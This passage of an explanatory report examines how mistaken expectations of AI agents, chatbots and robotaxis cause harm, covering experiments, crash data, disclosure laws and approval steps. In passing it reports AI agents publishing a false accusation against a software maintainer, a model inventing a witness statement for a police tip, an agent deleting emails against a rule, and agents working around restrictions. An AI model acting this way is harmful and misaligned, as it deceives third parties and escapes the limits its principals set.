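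About a week later, managers had 20 minutes to find errors the researchers had planted in five budgets or job descriptions. Managers in the same field got the same documents. The researchers told one group that it had used an AI tool to draft the documents, another that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an "AI employee" it supervised, and a third that the drafts came from Alex, a human employee. The analysis covered 813 managers.

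Across the whole sample, the AI employee label made no significant difference to how well people checked, how often they asked for another review or whom they held responsible. Differences appeared only among managers whose organisations already had AI agents on their org charts. The table shows these managers' results, with the effect on all managers in the last column.

| | Baseline: "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" | Change with "human employee" | Change with "AI employee", all managers |
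|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of checking (0 to 1) | 0.44 | −0.07 | +0.05 | 0.00 |
| Asked for another review when it could cost them | 50% | +22 points | −14 points | +3 points |
| Responsibility they assigned to themselves | 51% | −9 points | +6 points | −2 points |
| Responsibility they assigned to the AI system | 19% | +8 points | not applicable | +3 points |

The accuracy score, known as F1, combines the share of errors a manager caught (R) with the share of the manager's flags that marked real errors (P):

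F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A manager who flags everything gets a low P, and one who flags only the most obvious error gets a low R. The fall of 0.07 is about 16% of the baseline.

Wiles and colleagues conclude that these managers put the AI employee in a category of its own, although they behaved like people who trust a colleague's work too much. If they had treated ALEX-3 as a human colleague, they should have checked its work about as well as other managers checked work they thought was Alex's. Instead they checked it less well, while the managers told about Alex checked no worse than those told about an AI tool. The managers told about ALEX-3 also held it responsible, although nobody can discipline it or take it to court.

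People who treat an AI agent as a human assistant may apply only part of their idea of an employee to it. When a spreadsheet contains a mistake, the person using it usually feels that the mistake is theirs. PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn't Answer to Anyone* quotes Wiles as saying that if you called the spreadsheet Steve, you might come to believe that Steve had made the mistake. In Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, a manager describes colleagues who ask why Kevin, their AI agent, got something wrong. A manager has some reason to leave the checking to a human employee, who can explain a mistake, learn from it and worry about his job. An AI agent can do at most the first two, and only in part.

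The evidence for this is limited. If the same 23% applied to the 813 managers, only about 190 of them had AI on their organisation's chart, or a little over 60 for each label. The label's effect on accuracy differed by 0.084 between managers with and without AI on their charts (95% confidence interval roughly 0.01 to 0.16). Its effect on requests for another review differed by 25 points (8 to 42). The results for responsibility were weaker and not statistically significant by the usual standard.

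The descriptions also differed in more than the label. Managers in the tool group read that they had recently started using the tool themselves, while ALEX-3 was described as having been on the team for six months and having drafted the documents alone. People might check less carefully after working with any system for six months, whatever its title. Organisations that put AI on their charts were also larger on average, and their managers were more junior. The researchers looked at company size, industry and managers' own use of AI, and none produced the same pattern.

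Asking for another review may also have been a good decision. The researchers paid managers for requesting one if they had caught fewer than half the errors, and penalised them if they had caught more. When the AI was labelled an employee, managers in organisations with AI on their charts made the right choice about 17 percentage points more often. They checked less well, but many seem to have realised that someone else should look. In a real office, another review would make more work for a colleague, but it could also stop the error getting through.

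Popular accounts have made the result sound more general than it was. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports that managers found 18% fewer errors when the researchers presented AI as an employee, and Fortune (2026) describes a similar result. Neither mentions that it applied to a minority of the managers. The experiment gives little reason to think that calling an agent an employee will make managers careless at a company that has never put one on its organisation chart. It also didn't measure whether people give a named agent more access to email or files, which is the kind of access that led to Yue's and Lemkin's problems.

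### Messages with nobody behind them

Yue and Lemkin knew that they had handed work to a machine, but an outsider who receives an agent's message may not know that a machine wrote it. The client who gets a price from the manager's agent will assume that someone at the manager's company worked it out and stands by it.

People also assume that a writer has something to lose. Open-source maintainers look after freely shared software and decide which contributions from outsiders to accept. In February 2026 one maintainer had a dispute with an AI contributor and wrote about it in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, which is listed in *'Claude-4 AI' directory*, a collection of links on AI. Human contributors have written angry posts about maintainers too, but a competent programmer would usually hesitate, because other maintainers would read the post and remember who wrote it.

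A reader who thinks a person wrote such a post may take it more seriously, assuming that nobody would risk their reputation without a real grievance. An agent has no career to damage and can write another post in seconds. The maintainer clearly knew that the author was an agent, so only other people could have made this mistake, and one person's story can't show how many did. Even if every reader knew a machine wrote the post, its false accusation could still have hurt the maintainer.

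In a potentially more serious case, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026 through a website about unsolved murders. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the tip: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." The model left the name and contact fields empty. The website's records listed the tip as spam and it never reached investigators, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, nearly twelve weeks later.

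Anthropic had instructed the model to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a page that asks for tips about a murder, the obvious task is to send one. No competent human assistant would have done so, because anyone would understand that the form was connected to a real investigation and a grieving family. If the instructions didn't rule out such pages, the people who wrote them may have assumed a limit on scope that the model did not apply. But inventing a witness statement is wrong under almost any instruction, and a model that does it has also failed at the task.

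Nobody at the police department read the tip, so it misled nobody there. If a detective had read it, they might have believed that somebody saw something, though the police already treat anonymous tips with caution. Knowing that some tips come from machines would help only a little. Suppose one anonymous tip in 20 is useful, and agents begin to send as many false tips as people send in total. Only one in 40 would then be useful. Even if detectives knew this, they couldn't tell which tips came from agents, so they would have to check twice as many to find the same number of real leads, or miss some.

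## Can harm from wrong expectations be separated from the machine's own faults?

Summer Yue lost more than 200 emails both because her agent broke a rule and because she had trusted it with the power to delete them. To separate these causes, we can ask how the loss would have changed if she had expected something different but the agent had behaved the same way. We can then ask how it would have changed if the agent had behaved differently but her expectations had stayed the same.

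Let L(b, e) be the average loss when a machine behaves in way b and the people around it have expectation e. Let e* be an accurate expectation of that same behaviour, and b′ some other behaviour, such as a human driver's. Then:

Expectation effect = L(b, e) − L(b, e*)

Behaviour effect = L(b, e) − L(b′, e)

A driver with an accurate expectation knows how often a robotaxi stops at amber lights, but not whether it will stop at a particular one. The expectation effect is zero if that knowledge would have made no difference, as with the woman stuck behind two Waymos at a green light. It can also be negative, because a driver who rightly believes that a robotaxi nearly always yields may cut in front of it and occasionally cause a crash that a less informed driver would have avoided.

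### Two cars and two kinds of follower

Suppose a company can sell either of two self-driving cars. One drives just like a person. The other brakes earlier and more gently for hazards, but also stops in places where a person would keep going. This table shows invented figures for how many times per million miles other drivers run into the back of each car.

| Drivers behind | Human-like car | Cautious car |
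|---|---|---|
| Expect a human driver | 4 | 6 |
| Know how both cars drive | 4 | 2 |

For the cautious car, the expectation effect is 6 − 2 = 4 crashes per million miles. For the human-like car it is zero, because people who expect a human driver are right about how it will move.

The behaviour effect of choosing the cautious car depends on what the drivers behind it expect. Among drivers who expect a human, the cautious car causes two more crashes per million miles than the human-like car, and among informed drivers it causes two fewer. In statistics, two effects *interact* when the size of one depends on the other. Here the interaction is (6 − 4) − (2 − 4) = 4 crashes per million miles.

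Drivers behind the cautious car hit it 6 − 4q times per million miles, where q is the proportion of them who are informed. The cautious car is therefore safer than the human-like car only when more than half of those drivers are informed. The same car, with the same software, could have a worse record than human drivers in a city where it has just arrived and a better record in one where drivers are used to it.

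The two effects can also overlap. The engineer who generalised from one impressive answer, as people tend to, gave a language model 300 maths questions, and it got 100 of them wrong. There would have been no loss from wrong answers if she had known which kind it would fail and kept those back, or if the model had been able to do them. It would therefore be misleading to say that her expectation caused half of the loss and the model the other half.

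### What each kind of study can measure

To measure an expectation effect, researchers have to keep the machine's behaviour the same and change what people believe about it. The travel-bot experiment varied job titles, and the org-chart experiment varied descriptions of who had drafted a document.

Soni and colleagues did the same with cars, as did Mohammad and colleagues, but changing a label doesn't necessarily make anyone's expectation accurate. A person always drove the Prius in Soni's study, so the "self-driving" sticker misled participants. These experiments show whether beliefs affect driving. To estimate the effect of expectations for a robotaxi, researchers would need a car that moves differently from a human-driven one and a truthful description of how it moves.

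They would also need to measure harm, or something close to it. Mohammad and colleagues excluded 19 trials because a collision made it impossible to tell what the driver had decided. With so few collisions, they could hardly have compared how many crashes each label led to.

A label can only test the effect of expectations if it also changes what people expect. In *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* (2024), many cyclists noticed nothing unusual about an automated vehicle, and most said it made no difference to them whether somebody was in the driver's seat. If a study like this finds no effect, the reason may only be that everyone had the same expectation.

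*Gap Acceptance Behavior at Priority Intersections* (Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah, 2022) describes the real experiment closest to the invented table. In a simulator, 95 drivers had to join a major road where half the cars were automated. The researchers varied how the automated cars drove and whether participants could recognise them. Participants drove among the cars before reaching each junction, so they could learn what to expect. The researchers then estimated each group's *critical gap*, roughly the shortest gap in traffic that a driver will accept.

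| Automated cars | Defensive | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Recognisable | 6.15 seconds | 6.86 seconds |
| Not recognisable | 6.53 seconds | 6.31 seconds |

When people could recognise the automated cars, they wanted a longer gap in front of the aggressive ones. When they couldn't, they accepted a slightly shorter gap in aggressive traffic. As in the invented example, the effect of the cars' behaviour reversed depending on what people knew. But the difference in the second row was only just statistically significant, and that row also seems to include gaps in front of human-driven cars, since participants couldn't tell which were which. A shorter gap also isn't necessarily worse, particularly in front of a car that reliably slows down.

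Crash totals can't separate the two effects, because each total comes from a single combination of the cars' behaviour and other people's expectations. Comparing Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers doesn't separate them either, because the behaviour differs and the expectations may too. We can learn even less from a single crash, such as the one in Denver, because nobody knows what would have happened if the driver behind had expected something else. Zoox's software update comes closer to showing the effect of behaviour alone, because the company changed how its cars braked while other people's expectations presumably stayed much the same.

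An overall figure can also change when neither behaviour nor expectations do. In the simulator study by Chen and colleagues, people who followed both cars and automated trucks on the same drive were less than 1.5 seconds behind for 28% of the time they followed cars, but only 13% of the time they followed trucks. Adding trucks was therefore enough to lower the overall share of time spent that close.

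Recordings of real traffic can't separate the effects either, because a driver who cuts in closely may be correct to expect the other car to make room. Alhuraish and colleagues found that in the two seconds after a close cut-in, Waymo cars slowed by a median of 2.4 km/h, compared with 1.4 km/h for human-driven cars, so a driver who counted on the Waymo to make room was often right.

### Careful cars that are hard to read

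A cautious car can still make things harder for the people around it. In *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues (2024) used recordings from Waymo's and Lyft's automated cars to study about 2,600 encounters at junctions where every road has a stop sign, so drivers have to work out among themselves who goes first.

When the automated cars went second, they left more time than human drivers did. Where two paths crossed, a Waymo reached the crossing point on average 5.3 seconds after the first car had cleared it, compared with 4.1 seconds for a human driver following another human. In Lyft's recordings, the figures were 7.4 and 4.7 seconds.

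The researchers also calculated how hard the second car would have had to brake to stop before the point where the paths met:

Required braking = v² / (2d)

Here v is the second car's speed and d is its distance from that point. For example, a car 40 metres away travelling at 8 metres per second would need to slow by 0.8 metres per second every second. For each encounter, the researchers took the highest value reached before the first car was out of the way. The table gives the averages of these values in metres per second squared.

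| First car, then second car | Waymo, crossing | Waymo, merging | Lyft, crossing | Lyft, merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, then human | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Automated, then human | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Human, then automated | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

Drivers going second needed to brake 30% to 53% harder after an automated car than after a human driver. The braking was still gentle on average. At the highest figure, 0.89 m/s², a car travelling at 30 mph would take about 100 metres to stop. The recordings contained no crashes, so they don't show whether the difference ever hurts anyone.

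Rahmani and colleagues suggest that drivers couldn't tell whether the automated car was yielding or going, so they hesitated and slowed down late. But the researchers only had recordings of how the cars moved, so other explanations are possible. Some drivers may have come closer because they trusted the automated car to get out of the way. A car that pulls away slowly also blocks the junction for longer, which could bring the next driver closer even if that driver expected it to be slow. Lyft's cars did pull away more gently than human drivers, but Waymo's accelerated much as human drivers do, so slow starts can't easily explain the Waymo figures.

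People also seem to have understood Lyft's cars quite well. The researchers estimated which car would reach the meeting point first if neither changed speed. Human drivers who went ahead of a Lyft car had quite often been on course to arrive second, so they may have sped up or refused to slow down. The researchers didn't find this pattern with Waymos. They think human drivers took advantage of Lyft's more conservative driving, which they could do only if they had predicted it correctly.

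Asking people gives better evidence of confusion. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), one participant complained that an automated car "didn't know what he wanted to do", and another called its driving unpredictable. Participants had no clear information about which cars were automated, so the difficulty seems to have come from how the car moved rather than from its label.

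### Is a surprising machine a bad one?

These results suggest an objection to separating the two effects. Drivers signal, slow down early and keep to their lane partly so that others can predict what they will do. If being predictable is part of driving well, a car that keeps surprising people is a bad driver, and harm from misreading it is another result of its poor driving. The same goes for an assistant who keeps surprising her employer.

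Research on testing automated cars gives this objection some support. In *From Driverless Dilemmas to More Practical Common-Sense Tests for Automated Vehicles*, De Freitas, Censi and colleagues (2021) point out that we presume people who pass a driving test have the common sense to handle new situations. They argue that we probably shouldn't presume the same of automated cars, and propose testing the cars for common sense as well as the rules of the road. According to *Driverless Dilemmas*, a summary of the paper by Inside Autonomous Vehicles, other road users should be able to expect automated cars to behave safely, predictably and reasonably.

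But whether something is predictable depends on who is predicting it. Suppose human drivers stop before a certain right turn 10% of the time, and the drivers behind a robotaxi expect the same of it. If the robotaxi stops 90% of the time, it will keep surprising them, but it won't surprise someone who has watched it for a week.

Surprisal, the measure of how unexpected an event is, can separate these two sources of surprise. If a machine does x with probability p(x), and an observer gives x the probability q(x), the observer's average surprisal is:

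H(p) + D(p‖q)

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

H(p), called *entropy*, measures how irregular the machine's behaviour is. Even an observer who knew all its habits would face this much surprise. D(p‖q) is the extra surprise that comes from expecting the wrong thing. The table compares the robotaxi with an erratic one that stops at random half the time, again with invented figures.

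| Robotaxi | Its own irregularity, H(p) | Extra surprise for someone expecting a human, D(p‖q) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops 90% of the time | 0.47 bits | 2.54 bits | 3.01 bits |
| Stops 50% of the time | 1.00 bit | 0.74 bits | 1.74 bits |

Someone who expects a human driver finds the consistent robotaxi more surprising than the erratic one, while someone who knows both cars finds it less surprising. An engineer can measure how irregularly a car drives, and whether it detects pedestrians, stops in time and obeys signals, without asking anybody what they expected. These measures can count towards task competence, which doesn't depend on how others respond. The extra surprise can't count towards it, because it would shrink as the neighbours got used to the car, even if the software never changed.

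A stronger version of the objection is that good drivers allow for what others expect. An instructor might tell a pupil who stops dead at every empty junction that the person behind won't be ready for it. The designers of a robotaxi know that most drivers behind it are used to human drivers, so they could reasonably count suiting those drivers as part of the job. By that standard, the cautious car in the first example drives worse than the human-like one until most of the drivers behind it know what to expect.

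People can reasonably use the word "competent" in this way, but doing so makes the claim that competent machines cause no harm through misreading true by definition. We then can't use the claim to judge whether better sensors, braking and planning will prevent the harm. In the first example they might not, because drivers who expected a human driver could keep hitting a car that made no mistakes in perception or control.

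### Predictable and legible

In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguish two skills that "being predictable" combines. A movement is *predictable* if it is what an observer who already knows the robot's goal would expect. It is *legible* if an observer who doesn't know the goal can quickly work it out. Their experiments confirmed that the two can conflict.

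Suppose a driver at a four-way stop thinks the robotaxi opposite is equally likely to go or to yield. The driver believes that cars about to go creep forward at first 55% of the time and pull out firmly 45% of the time, while cars that are yielding creep 95% of the time and move firmly 5%. Creeping is therefore the more predictable way for the robotaxi to set off, but a driver who sees it creep will think there is only a 37% chance that it is going (0.55 / 1.50), compared with 90% if it pulls out firmly (0.45 / 0.50).

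The robotaxi can therefore make its intention clearer by doing something slightly less expected. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) designed robot movements to depart from what people would expect and tested them on people new to the robot. Small departures made the robot's goal easier to identify, while large ones made people less sure of it.

This is another reason not to treat every surprise as a fault. It also shows that engineers can sometimes reduce misreading by changing the machine, without anyone having to learn anything. But the engineers still need to know what observers believe. If drivers in another city thought that yielding cars often moved off firmly, they would learn much less from the same movement.

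### Blame and repair

If designers treat meeting other people's expectations as part of a machine's job, its maker is responsible when it surprises someone and should change the machine. Otherwise, it is easier to blame the person who was surprised, or whoever failed to warn them. A company might then say that its car drove perfectly and that the driver behind misjudged it.

Calculating L(b, e) doesn't settle who is to blame. If Jake Moffatt had known that Air Canada's chatbot was wrong about bereavement fares, he would have lost nothing, so the expectation effect equals his entire loss. The tribunal still held the airline responsible. A person can have no duty to hold an accurate expectation, even if it would have prevented the loss.

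The difficulty of each fix also matters. Zoox could update its software much more easily than it could teach every motorcyclist how its cars braked. But always changing the machine to suit people's habits could also lead to deaths. In the first example, the company could eliminate the expectation effect by selling the human-like car, which other drivers would hit 4 times per million miles. If it sold the cautious car and taught every driver behind it what to expect, they would hit it only twice per million miles. The better choice depends on how many drivers the company could inform and how many crashes would happen before it did.

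### Expecting too little

People can also lose out by expecting too little of a machine. *Algorithm aversion* is a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it does better than a person, often after seeing it make a mistake. It is a form of misreading only if people judge the machine as they would a person, which is a different mistake from distrusting all computers. Some parents may have judged the chatbot Dewey this way, taking one silly answer as a sign of general incompetence.

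Ma and Zhang warn in *Drivers trust, acceptance, and takeover behaviors in fully automated vehicles* that people may be reluctant to ride in automated cars, even though the cars could make driving much safer. The IIHS crash rates (4.06 per million miles for human drivers and 1.28 for Waymo's cars) give a rough estimate of how many crashes this reluctance could add. If people drove a million miles themselves because they didn't trust a robotaxi, there would be about 2.8 more crashes, assuming similar roads. Robotaxis also drive empty between passengers. If a million miles with passengers required another half a million empty miles, the difference would fall to about 2.1.

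Too little trust can also waste time at work. Suppose an AI agent makes a serious mistake in one email out of 100, each mistake takes an hour to fix, and checking an email takes two minutes. Someone who checks all 100 spends 200 minutes to save 60. They might do this if they believed the agent got one email in ten wrong, because they would then expect to save 600 minutes. The expectation effect is a loss of 140 minutes per 100 emails, even though checking catches every mistake. If each mistake took ten hours to fix, they would be right to check every email, even with an accurate idea of the error rate.

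Expecting too little of an automated car often causes only a short delay. A driver who distrusts a robotaxi and stays further back loses a second or two and has more time to brake. Low expectations cause more trouble when someone has to go first. Soni and colleagues mention a study in which cyclists gave way to an automated car more often after reading negative information about it. If the car was also waiting for the cyclist, neither would move.

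Harm from expecting too little of a machine is harder to see than harm from expecting too much. When someone is hurt after trusting a machine, there may be a crash report or a court case. But if a driver crashes after choosing their own car over a safer robotaxi, the police record an ordinary accident, and nobody records that the driver avoided the robotaxi.

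## What reduces wrong expectations, and at what cost?

People can lose out by expecting too little of an AI system as well as too much, so a remedy that only makes them warier may also do harm. Companies and lawmakers have four main options. They can make the system behave as people expect, tell people that it is a machine, teach them how it behaves, or give it a narrower job.

### Making the machine behave as people expect

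For years Waymo's cars in San Francisco were unusually polite. If one reached a stop sign at the same time as another car, it let the other go first. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes how they have since become more forceful. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive". He said Waymo needed to do this to expand in such a busy city, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic.

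Ludwick gave the example of a delivery truck stopped in the road. Drivers aren't supposed to cross a double yellow line, but they aren't supposed to obstruct traffic either. A person stuck behind the truck would cross the line to get round it, and Waymo's cars now do the same.

This remedy works even for people who know nothing about robotaxis. A driver following one doesn't have to notice that it is automated, because a guess based on how human drivers behave is more likely to be right.

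But human drivers also break rules. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, near San Francisco, stopped a Waymo that had made a U-turn in front of a sign forbidding it. Bindley also describes a Waymo that changed lanes without signalling, and a second-hand report of one that rolled through a stop sign. Waymo says it designs its cars to come to a full stop, and Ludwick would not discuss particular incidents, so we can't tell whether the new driving style caused any of these. People often fail to signal, but this makes a car harder to predict, so copying human drivers doesn't always help the people nearby.

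The change can also surprise people who had learned the old driving style. Marc Schreiber was walking across a crosswalk in front of a Waymo, which began to accelerate as soon as he was past it. "I was taken off guard," he told Bindley. Many human drivers do the same, but Schreiber seems to have been surprised because he had correctly learned, before Waymo changed its cars, that they were more patient than people.

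A company may also have to give up some caution to make its cars behave as other drivers expect. Another San Francisco resident, Cossette Drossler, told Bindley that she doesn't want to be behind a Waymo that stops completely in a quiet neighbourhood with nobody around. The law requires a full stop, but a driver like her doesn't expect one there. She makes rolling stops herself when she thinks it is safe, though she doesn't entirely trust the car to judge when that is.

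Bindley's article includes no data on how the new style has affected crashes. It repeats Waymo's figure of 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers, but that covers about 100 million miles, including the years when the cars drove more politely. Waymo's record on rear-end injury crashes looks better in the figures up to June 2026 than in those up to January 2025. The new style may have helped, but the later figures also include new cities and cover nearly five times as many miles, which makes any real difference easier to detect. A fairer test would compare how often other drivers hit the car from behind under the old and new software on the same streets.

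### Marking self-driving cars

Anyone who recognises a robotaxi's roof sensors can already tell what the car is. A company could make this more obvious with a sign or a coloured lamp, but that would help other drivers only if they also knew how robotaxis drive.

Drivers in the junction simulator adjusted sensibly to automated cars they could recognise, but they had watched the cars beforehand, and many drivers in a city new to robotaxis won't have done that. If all companies used the same mark, a motorcyclist couldn't use it to distinguish a Waymo from a Zoox with a braking defect. Marking the cars could also encourage drivers to cut in closely because they count on the car to give way.

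An external display could instead show what the car is about to do. In the earlier example, two cars were travelling at 30 mph, 1.5 seconds apart, and a surprised driver took 1.7 seconds to react and hit the car in front. If a display lit up half a second before the car in front braked, and the driver responded to it as quickly as to brake lights, they would start braking 1.2 seconds after that car and stop about 4 metres short of it. A display that lit up at the same moment as the brake lights and took a second to read would not help the driver.

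A car can give this early warning only of stops it has planned, such as yielding before a turn or picking up a passenger. It can't warn the driver behind before it brakes for an object it has detected by mistake, which is when that driver most needs the warning. A written message is more useful to a pedestrian waiting to cross, who has time to read it. But if the message tells her to go, she may forget that a car in the next lane might not stop.

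### Telling people they are talking to a machine

Whether chatbots and agents disclose that they are AI is now largely a legal matter. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies to design systems that deal directly with people so that people learn they are dealing with AI by the start of the first interaction. The requirement does not apply where this is obvious, or to some law enforcement systems.

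In July 2026, the EU postponed other parts of the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Rules for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 or August 2028, according to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) by the law firm Lewis Silkin. The EU also gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to the content they generate. It did not delay the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI.

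The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how companies can comply. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is calling the system an "assistant", which could also describe a person. Companies also can't argue that it's obvious users are dealing with a machine just because everybody knows chatbots exist.

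An agent must disclose that it is AI and whom it acts for. The manager's client, for example, might see an AI label and her company's name at the top of the email. The client would then know not to assume that somebody had thought about the price. The Commission doesn't require the label if a person has properly reviewed the message and sent it. If most companies follow this rule, people may start to assume that a human checked any unlabelled email. An agent's email that lacked the required label would then be more misleading than it is today.

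California's law is narrower. The California Legislature's *CA SB243* requires a notice if a reasonable person would otherwise think a companion chatbot was human. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and annual reporting starts in July 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Companion Chatbots (SB 243) enters into force with grace period*. The law excludes chatbots used only for customer service or business operations. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) notes that the law doesn't explain how to apply the reasonable-person test. A company could argue that no reasonable person would mistake its chatbot for a human and therefore give no notice, although children must get repeated notices.

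China's rules on "human-like interaction services" took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction, but not customer service or work assistants. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers must tell users that they are not interacting with a real person. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must repeat this in a pop-up, and show how long the user has been on the service after every two hours of continuous use. Fines for serious breaches can reach 200,000 yuan (about $30,000).

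### What a notice can't do

A notice corrects the belief that a chatbot is a person, but most people who misread chatbots don't hold that belief. Most participants in the ten-country experiment found GPT-4o at least somewhat human-like even though they knew it was a chatbot. Freire and colleagues describe an experiment by Park and colleagues in which labelling a chatbot as a chatbot didn't stop language expressing shared feelings from making it seem more human. The language didn't have this effect when the chatbot had a human name.

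Removing human-like features might not change much either. Ferrario and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Klein that combined many experiments on text chatbots. In that analysis, human-like cues slightly increased people's social responses, such as rapport and trust, and the effect varied with the kind of cue and the task.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch has discussed stronger ways to break the illusion, which Freire and colleagues summarise. A company could explain the system to new users before they begin, have the chatbot drop its character from time to time, or regularly invite users to change its personality settings. Someone who had just lowered their companion's warmth from eight to five would find it hard to miss that the warmth is a setting. But companies would be interrupting conversations that some people find comforting, and Freire and colleagues stress that such measures still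 need testing in the settings where people would use them.

The European Commission also warns that repeated notices can cause "banner blindness", in which people stop seeing messages that appear all the time. It considers a single prominent notice enough in most cases, but recommends reminders where the risk is higher, for example with AI companions or legal and health advice. New York instead requires a reminder every three hours of continuing use. A reminder could even backfire, since people in the Georgia Tech experiments were more willing to follow the agent that seemed less human.

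The bigger problem is that a notice reading "this is an AI" doesn't explain which duties are missing. The interviewees who thought health privacy law protected their chats already knew they were talking to a chatbot. To correct them, a notice would have to state the missing duty, for example by explaining that a court can order the company to hand over the conversation. It would also have to appear when someone starts to describe their diagnosis or lawsuit, since few people will remember it from sign-up.

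Lawmakers can also give companies the duties that users already expect. China's rules limit what providers may share with third parties without the user's consent. If a service detects that a user's life is in danger, its provider must promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact, much as a friend would. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that a California law signed on 10 September 2026 will require companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm by a minor. The law will also limit how long minors can talk to chatbots.

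Meeting one expectation can mean disappointing another. A teenager who confides in a chatbot may expect it to keep a secret but also to get help in an emergency. The new California law sometimes requires the company to tell the teenager's parents, and a false alarm would reveal the secret without preventing any harm. Some teenagers may stop confiding in the chatbot, including those who have nobody else to tell.

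### Teaching people what to expect

A warning can make people rely on a machine less without making them any better at spotting its mistakes. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. When its user rejects an answer, she answers the question herself and is right 60% of the time. If a general warning that AI makes mistakes leads her to reject a quarter of the model's answers at random, she ends up with 75 correct answers on average, fewer than if she had accepted them all. If a specific warning about the kind of question the model gets wrong leads her to reject 16 of the 20 wrong answers and only 4 of the right ones, she ends up with about 88.

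| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Questions right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| General warning | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Specific warning | 76 | 4 | 88 |

With the general warning, she accepts fewer wrong answers but makes more mistakes overall than she would have without it. The warning would look successful in a study that counted only the wrong answers she accepted.

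Some experiments described earlier suggest that people's expectations can be matched better to what a system can do. When researchers made a model's wording reflect its actual confidence, people estimated its accuracy better, although the study didn't measure what they would have done with the answers. People who watched the short video presenting language models as machines accepted fewer self-contradictory answers but agreed with the system about as often overall, so the video may have made them slightly more selective, and not just more suspicious.

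Showing people only a system's errors can make them trust it too little, as may have happened with the parents who saw Dewey's mistakes. A list of a system's failures should therefore include its success rate.

Uncertainty wording is also limited by how well confidence can be estimated. Freire and colleagues suggest a banner telling users when the estimated confidence in a response is low, but caution that a model's own stated confidence isn't a reliable estimate. If models are most overconfident on hard tasks, as they were in the recent test of commercial models, warnings based on that confidence will protect people least on the tasks where they most need protection. A company could instead base the warning on how often the system has been right about similar questions, if it has kept records of them.

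Teaching people how the technology works doesn't necessarily make it seem less human. Freire and colleagues describe research by Van Brummelen and colleagues on school pupils who learned to program Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. A curriculum of this kind improved pupils' understanding of several aspects of AI. But after week-long programming workshops, pupils thought Alexa was more intelligent and felt closer to it, and they didn't rate it as significantly less human-like. This may not be a failure, since someone who has built a useful program with Alexa could have good reason to think more highly of it. The ratings also don't show whether the pupils had become better at predicting what Alexa would do.

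Practice alone doesn't reliably reduce wrong expectations either. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, about a third of the people using the human-like AI still chose to give it every problem after 60 rounds of feedback.

What people learn about a model can quickly go out of date. Between Epoch AI's tests in October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released new versions of their best models. A user who had memorised the old version's weak spots might avoid tasks the new one could do, and trust it with tasks it had become worse at. General habits, such as trying a few easy questions of each kind before relying on any model, stay useful for longer.

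### Narrowing the job

Companies can also limit what the machine can do instead of relying on people's expectations. People usually cite the incidents with deleted emails and databases to argue for two such limits. With a *confirmation step*, the software holds an action until the principal approves it. With *limited permissions*, the agent's account can't perform the action at all.

Both work differently from an instruction, which an agent can lose or ignore. If Summer Yue's email provider had blocked her agent from deleting anything, that limit would have held regardless of what the model remembered or what she expected of it. But the limit has to be one the agent can't change or bypass, because agents have worked around restrictions when they could.

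Confirmation steps take time and attention. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day, of which four are hard to undo, such as sending a message to a client. If each approval takes ten seconds, approving everything takes 33 minutes a day, while approving only those four takes 40 seconds.

Asking for approval less often may also be safer. As an invented example, suppose one in 100 hard-to-undo actions is a mistake, or about one every 25 working days. Someone asked to approve every action will see about 5,000 requests for each of these mistakes, and may well be clicking without reading by the time it comes. Someone asked only about the four hard-to-undo actions each day will see 100. If the first person catches 20% of these mistakes and the second catches 80%, asking less often stops four times as many. The European Commission's worry that people no longer see banners applies just as well to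 approval buttons.

It is hard to decide which actions need approval. The manager's rule about email failed because the agent sent a text message. A rule covering anything sent outside the company would have applied to both. A designer can also make more actions reversible, for instance by having the agent move emails to a folder that empties after 30 days instead of deleting them immediately. Nobody then has to approve each deletion, but the company temporarily keeps data that somebody wanted deleted.

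The person approving also needs to know what they are looking at. The Commission says that agents should identify themselves as AI to the people instructing them at key steps such as authorisation, including when the agents rely on another AI system's output. A manager might look harder at a price if she could see from the request that a second agent had supplied it. But if she approves a mistake, the company that made the agent may blame her for it, even if the request gave her no realistic chance of noticing it.

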